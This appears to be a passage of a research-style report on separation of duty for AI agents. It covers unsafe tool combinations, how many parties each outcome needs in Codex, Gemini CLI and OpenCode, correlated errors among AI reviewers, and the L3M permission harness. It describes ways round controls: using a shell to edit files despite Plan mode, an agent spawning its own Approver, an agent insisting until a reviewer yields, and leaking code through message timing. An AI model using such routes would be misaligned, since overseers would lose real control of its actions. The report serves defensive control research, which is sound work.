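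The complete list can be enormous. Suppose a forbidden outcome requires 20 conditions, and either of two tools can satisfy each condition. Each tool has a rule that gives its condition, and one further rule turns all 20 conditions into the forbidden outcome. Every way of choosing one tool per condition is a minimal unsafe set, so 40 tools produce

2²⁰ = 1,048,576

such sets. Spera's definition allows any capability in a set, including the conditions themselves and the forbidden outcome. Each condition then has three options, and the forbidden outcome is a minimal unsafe set by itself. This makes 3²⁰ + 1 sets, or about 3.5 billion.

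Spera suggests computing the list in advance, so that a company can check any new team by looking for a listed set among the team's capabilities. In this example, computing the team's closure would be much quicker, as it takes at most 60 subtractions. The monitor in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* avoids part of the problem by checking only combinations that involve a component the agent is currently using.

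The company would learn how few tools an attacker needs to control by finding the smallest unsafe set of tools. Finding that set is NP-hard because the set cover problem is a special case. In the radio example, each mast becomes a tool, each town becomes a condition, and a rule leads from each mast to each town it reaches. A final rule produces the forbidden outcome when all six town conditions hold. Two tools can reach that outcome exactly when two masts can reach every town. The unsafe set may contain only tools, because otherwise the smallest one would always be the set containing just the forbidden outcome.

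The question closest to enforcement verification concerns exclusions between tools. Suppose the company forbids certain pairs of tools and wants to know whether every set of tools that obeys these exclusions is safe. The problem for roles translates directly into this one:

- Each role becomes a tool.
- Each permission in the policy becomes a condition, with a rule from every role that carries it.
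- One rule turns all the conditions into a forbidden outcome.

This problem is coNP-complete. It is coNP-hard by Li and colleagues' theorem about pairwise exclusions and one-person policies, because a permitted set of tools that reaches the forbidden outcome corresponds to a person who obeys the exclusions but holds every permission. It is in coNP because a single permitted but unsafe set is a short proof that the answer is "no", and one closure computation can check it.

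Verification can be fast even when there are many minimal unsafe sets. The example with 20 conditions has over a million such sets, but only two tools satisfy each condition, so verifying pairwise exclusions is a 2-SAT problem, which can be solved quickly.

Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) found similar hardness in next-generation access control, a model that grants access through attributes of users and resources. In *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model*, they proved that the model's safety problem is coNP-complete under mild assumptions, and that real-world examples of mutually exclusive attributes come close to the worst case. Under further realistic assumptions, their algorithm was still much faster than exhaustive search.

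### Updating the rules

The same model can be written in Datalog, a database language made of if-then rules. Computing the closure takes the same work in Datalog, so checking one agent is no faster. The Datalog version also contains the same mistaken coNP claim.

The translation makes existing database methods available, which helps when the rules change often. Spera proposes an audit that lists the capabilities an agent can reach through joint rules, the capabilities that are one step away, and the additions that would unlock the most. Computing the audit from scratch takes roughly one closure computation for every capability in the model. After a change, a Datalog method called delete-and-rederive recalculates only the results that the change affects. If a new tool affects five capabilities out of 1,000, the estimates in *Safety as Computation* imply about 200 times less computation than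 starting from scratch.

Datalog methods can also record which starting capabilities led to each result. Spera uses these records to decide when a customer-service system may reuse an old answer. Suppose the system calculated one customer's balance using personal data that another customer's session may not read. A cache that compares only the wording of answers could return that balance in the other customer's session. Spera's cache first checks whether the current session can reach the capabilities behind the answer. In a test on 1,000 dialogues, the wording-based cache returned 143 answers that this check would have blocked.

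### Missing rules

All these checks depend on a complete list of rules. Spera extracts rules from MultiWOZ, about 10,000 conversations in which people book hotels, trains and restaurants. The method keeps a rule if its output followed its inputs at least 75% of the time, and produces 34 rules over 43 capabilities. For any rule it keeps, there is at most about a 1.1% chance that the sample passed the 75% threshold while the true rate was below 60%.

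This limits the number of false rules, which would make the closure too large and cause false alarms. A missing rule is more dangerous, because the computer may then approve an agent that can reach something forbidden. The 75% threshold would discard a combination that leaks data one time in ten, and a combination nobody has tried does not appear in the records.

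## Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI: how many parties an action needs

Researchers can list the outcomes an organisation cares about, such as deleting a file or deploying an application, and test who can bring them about in a real system, instead of listing rules for combining tools. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) did this for three coding agents, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, and OpenCode. It tested 13 configurations against 599 outcomes, which ranged from reading a credentials file to changing business records.

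### Minimal sufficient coalitions

A coalition is a set of parties, who may be people or AI agents. It is sufficient for an outcome if its members can bring about the outcome without anyone else. A sufficient coalition is minimal if removing any one member would make it insufficient.

Chen and colleagues give the example of a bank that wants to compensate a client:

- If the case handler has no access to payments, no coalition is sufficient.
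- If the case handler can pay directly, the case handler alone is a minimal sufficient coalition.
- If the case handler can only request payments and a payment reviewer can only approve them, the only minimal sufficient coalition contains both.

If m is the size of the smallest sufficient coalition, a separation policy that requires at least k people holds exactly when m is at least k or no coalition can complete the task. In the purchasing department's original assignment, m was 2 (Alice and Bob), so the three-person policy failed.

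Chen and colleagues take the smallest coalition across all the states a configuration allows, including those in which agents have created more agents, whereas the safety check covers only the present state. Their approach is closer to enforcement verification, with the configuration's settings in place of exclusion constraints.

### How the researchers found the coalitions

Chen and colleagues first read the source code of fixed versions of the three programs to find which parties each configuration has and what each party may do. They then carried out the outcomes in controlled environments with made-up data and credentials. They judged success by the result rather than the command, so a deployment, for example, counted only if the running application changed. Finally, they looked for smaller coalitions and recorded why none would work. This gave 599 × 13 = 7,787 records.

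The researchers supplied the approvals themselves, so m measures whether an approval is necessary, not how likely a real reviewer is to give it. If they overlooked a way to reach an outcome, the true m could be lower than they found, but not higher.

An agent may create others without limit, so the list of possible coalitions can be infinite. Chen and colleagues therefore group agents that have the same permissions into classes and record only how many members of each class a coalition has. A coalition of any two assistants and one reviewer is recorded as (2, 1).

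Even the list of these patterns can be infinite, but finding m doesn't require all of them. Coalition sizes are whole numbers, so some state attains the minimum, and one such state is enough for each outcome. One more state per class is enough to record the smallest minimal coalition that includes a member of that class. With c classes, the whole description therefore needs at most

599 × (c + 1)

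states. For a Codex mode with two classes, the assistant and the user, this is 1,797. The theorem guarantees that these states exist, but the researchers still have to find them.

### What they measured

The table gives the number of outcomes by the smallest number of parties that can bring them about. The average leaves out impossible outcomes.

| Configuration | One party | Two | Three | Impossible | Average |
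| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex, Ask or Auto | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 | 1.467 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build or Plan | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 1.000 |
| Gemini, Default | 79 | 473 | 0 | 47 | 1.857 |
| Gemini, Default with review | 11 | 68 | 473 | 47 | 2.837 |
| Gemini, Auto-edit | 170 | 382 | 0 | 47 | 1.692 |
| Gemini, Auto-edit with review | 11 | 159 | 382 | 47 | 2.672 |
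| Gemini, Yolo | 545 | 7 | 0 | 47 | 1.013 |
| Gemini, Yolo with review | 11 | 534 | 7 | 47 | 1.993 |
| Gemini, Plan | 69 | 7 | 0 | 523 | 1.092 |
| Gemini, Plan with review | 11 | 58 | 7 | 523 | 1.947 |

In Codex's two approval modes, Ask and Auto, 279 of the 597 possible outcomes need a second party. That party is the user in Ask mode and an AI reviewer called Guardian in Auto mode. Switching to Full Access makes only two more outcomes possible, but it removes the need for a second party, so the assistant can bring about all 599 alone.

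Gemini's optional model review adds an AI reviewer to the existing checks. In Default mode, 473 outcomes need the assistant and the user, and with review turned on they also need the reviewer. Only 11 outcomes finish before the review stage and still need one party.

The averages are less useful for checking a separation policy, because such a policy concerns a particular task. Yolo mode with review averages almost two parties, but an organisation that needs two parties for one of those 11 outcomes doesn't have them. The average can also rise without any new check. It is higher in Plan mode than in Yolo mode, although both have seven two-party outcomes, because Plan mode makes 476 of the one-party outcomes impossible.

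### When another tool gives the same result

OpenCode's Plan mode is for planning changes, so it stops the main agent from using the ordinary file editor. But the agent can still run shell commands, which can also change files. Plan and Build therefore allow the same 537 outcomes, and one agent acting alone can bring about each of them. Gemini's Plan mode removes the shell, which cuts the possible outcomes from 552 to 76.

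An exclusion between tools can fail in the same way. Suppose a company forbids its agents to hold both the file editor and a deployment tool, so that no agent can change a program and deploy it. If an agent may still hold the shell and the deployment tool, it can do both, because the shell can also edit files. The purchasing department had to exclude both Engineering and Quality from Finance for the same reason.

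A shell is worse than an ordinary duplicate because it carries so many permissions. It can run programs such as database tools, network clients and version-control software. Barring agents from having both the shell and any sensitive tool will make many of them much less useful, but a company that allows the combination may not be enforcing its policy at all.

A sandbox can help by limiting what any command can reach. Chen and colleagues tested eight kinds of deletion, five inside the assistant's workspace and three outside it. In Codex's approval modes, the assistant could carry out the first five alone, but the other three needed a reviewer because the sandbox protected those files. OpenCode has no such sandbox, and one agent could carry out all eight, even though OpenCode normally asks the user to approve the three outside the workspace. The researchers privately reported weaknesses in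 both products' command checks to OpenAI and OpenCode.

### Copying authority without separating it

Chen and colleagues distinguish two effects of adding an agent. In authority replication, the new agent can do alone what another agent could already do alone. In authority separation, an agent that could previously act alone now needs the new agent to complete the action.

To measure the difference, they give each party a score for every outcome. The score is 1/d, where d is the size of the smallest minimal coalition that includes the party, or zero if there is none. A party's overall score is its average over all 599 outcomes. In Codex's Ask mode, the assistant scores

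(318 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.764.

When this assistant creates another, the new one inherits its permissions and approval settings and also scores 0.764. The first assistant's score doesn't change, because it needs no help from the new one. In OpenCode, the main agent can bring about all 537 outcomes alone, and so can a helper agent meant for exploring code. Gemini's helper, Investigator, can bring about only the 69 outcomes that require neither a shell nor the user.

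Separation lowers the original agent's score. Adding a model reviewer to Gemini's Yolo mode reduces the assistant's score from 0.916 to 0.468, because the assistant now needs the reviewer for almost everything.

Creating agents cannot raise m while the existing agents keep their permissions, since every old coalition still works. It can lower m if a new agent has a permission that the others lack. In Codex and OpenCode, each agent in a team of ten might be able to do the whole job alone, even though the team may look like an organisation with ten employees.

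Exclusion constraints do not prevent this, because they limit each agent separately. Suppose a company makes the roles Author and Approver mutually exclusive. An agent with the Author role could still create a second agent, give it the Approver role and tell it to approve the change. Each agent has only one role, and m is 2 if each counts as a separate party, even though the first agent arranged the approval. To prevent this, the company also has to control who can create an Approver and what instructions that agent receives.

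### Does a second agent count as a second party?

Chen and colleagues count each reviewer as a separate party, no matter how independent or careful it is. Whether this is reasonable depends on what the separation is for.

If the aim is to contain an attack, two copies of the same model can count as two parties. Each has its own context and tools, so malicious text that takes over one copy does not automatically reach the other or give the attacker the other's permissions. This works only if the copies pass each other very little text, as Alhindi's payments team showed.

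A reviewer made by the same company as the agent can still be a real obstacle. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a Codex user can override a denial for one action, but the retry goes back to the AI reviewer along with the override. The reviewer may still refuse if its policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of denial.

If the second party is there to notice mistakes, a second agent is worth much less, because models tend to make the same ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes they were worth with the formula

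n / (1 + (n−1)φ),

where n is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Here φ was 0.391, which gives 2.18 votes for nine models. For two models, it gives only 1.44. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, and the panel was only 0.2 percentage points more accurate than its best member.

Using models from different companies may help, but it doesn't solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models that shared a developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge.

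These studies mostly tested models on questions and grading rather than on approving an agent's actions. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) came closer by testing AI reviewers on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that wrote the pieces, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. One such review combined with one by a different model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than its independence. A weaker outside model was no better than the original model.

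People are not fully independent either. By Kohli's measure, human annotators had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models on the same three datasets. Human approvers also often accept dangerous requests, as the Claude Code testers did. The similar mistakes agents make are a reason not to treat their agreement as two independent opinions, but not a reason to do without them, since a careful AI reviewer may catch more than a careless person.

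An organisation could calculate m twice, once counting every agent separately and once counting all agents from one developer as one party. If Guardian and the Codex assistant count as one party, every possible outcome in Auto mode needs only one. Ask mode still has 279 outcomes that need two parties, because its reviewer is a person. Chen and colleagues' averages don't show this difference, which would matter to an organisation that wants human judgement in every sensitive action.

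According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators can already let an approval by its AI system, Copilot, count towards the number a proposed code change needs. This is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. Copilot can also review changes written by bots, including its own coding agent (GitHub, 2026).

GitHub is stricter about the person who asked for the change. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, that person's own approval of a Copilot change does not count towards the required number, so somebody else has to approve it. This stops users from getting around the approval requirement by having Copilot write the code. For the same reason, an organisation that wants two independent parties behind each change should require a second person to approve Copilot's changes, rather than rely on Copilot's approval.

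### L3M: splitting work by construction

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that builds separation of duty into how agents receive and use permissions. Each agent has a grant, a list of what it may do. When the agent starts, L3M creates a token for each permission in the grant, and a tool cannot carry out an operation without the right token. Malicious text can therefore change what an agent tries to do without giving it any new permissions.

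An agent can give any agent it creates only permissions from its own grant, and it cannot add permissions to itself. The researchers wrote L3M in Lean and used it to prove these limits. The limits stop authority from growing as agents create others, but they allow replication, because a new agent may receive the same permissions as its parent.

Some of L3M's splits apply to every agent, while others are patterns that users have to set up themselves:

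| First duty | Second duty | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use permissions | Grant them to that agent | Built in |
| Edit a build recipe | Approve it, which only a person can do | Built in |
| Suggest changes to shared instructions | Publish them, which only a person can do | Built in |
| Write mail to another group of agents | Deliver it | Built in |
| Write and compile a program | Run it | Left to the user |
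| Read private source code | Use the internet | Left to the user |
| Read an untrusted web page | Act on what it says | Left to the user |

L3M has a built-in rule for build recipes. When a person approves a recipe, L3M records a fingerprint of its exact contents, including any scripts it calls. If an agent edits the recipe or one of those scripts, the approval lapses and the recipe won't run until a person approves it again.

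For private source code, Eisenach and colleagues suggest using two agents. One can read the code but has no internet access. The other can search the internet but cannot read the code, and the two communicate only by mail. This enforces the policy

ssod⟨{read source, use internet}, 2⟩,

but L3M does not require it. If a user grants both permissions to one agent, L3M allows it.

The policy alone would not stop the first agent from mailing the code to the second, so Eisenach and colleagues also consider limiting the mail. If the first agent's messages always total 200 bytes, at most 1,600 bits of information about the code can get out, however much the second agent sends. This assumes that the agents can't communicate in other ways, such as through the timing of their messages. L3M does not yet enforce such a limit.

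To handle an untrusted web page, a small program gives it to an agent with no permissions and accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear" as an answer. The agent that acts sees only this answer. A malicious page can still cause a wrong answer, but it can't pass instructions to the acting agent. Both agents can use the same model, because the protection comes from their different permissions and the short list of answers.

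L3M also has a second model review risky actions, such as shell commands. Unlike Guardian, the reviewer has no tools, so it cannot carry out actions itself. (Guardian could bring about 134 of the 599 outcomes alone, although most of these only involved reading.) By default the reviewer is a smaller model, but if the user has not set one up, it is the same model as the agent. If the agent and the reviewer still disagree after discussing an action, L3M asks the user.

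With a user present, a reviewed command therefore needs both the agent and either the reviewer or the user. For unattended work, the user chooses in advance how L3M settles disagreements. If the answer is always "no", the agent needs the reviewer's approval. If it is always "yes", the agent can insist until the command runs, so m falls to 1 even though the reviewer still examines every command. Eisenach and colleagues treat review as an extra precaution and rely on the tokens to limit what agents can do.

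Eisenach and colleagues tested how these restrictions affected performance on 37 computing tasks, with three attempts at each. With a shell and no review, L3M solved 41.7% of the tasks at least once. Without a shell, using only tools whose effects L3M could undo or had limited in advance, it solved 27.0%. Claude Code, running the same model without permission checks, solved 59.5%, though they had not yet tuned L3M for performance. Reviewing shell commands made no significant difference to the success rate but required about 85% more model calls. The test did not include attacks, so it does not measure how much harm separation prevents.
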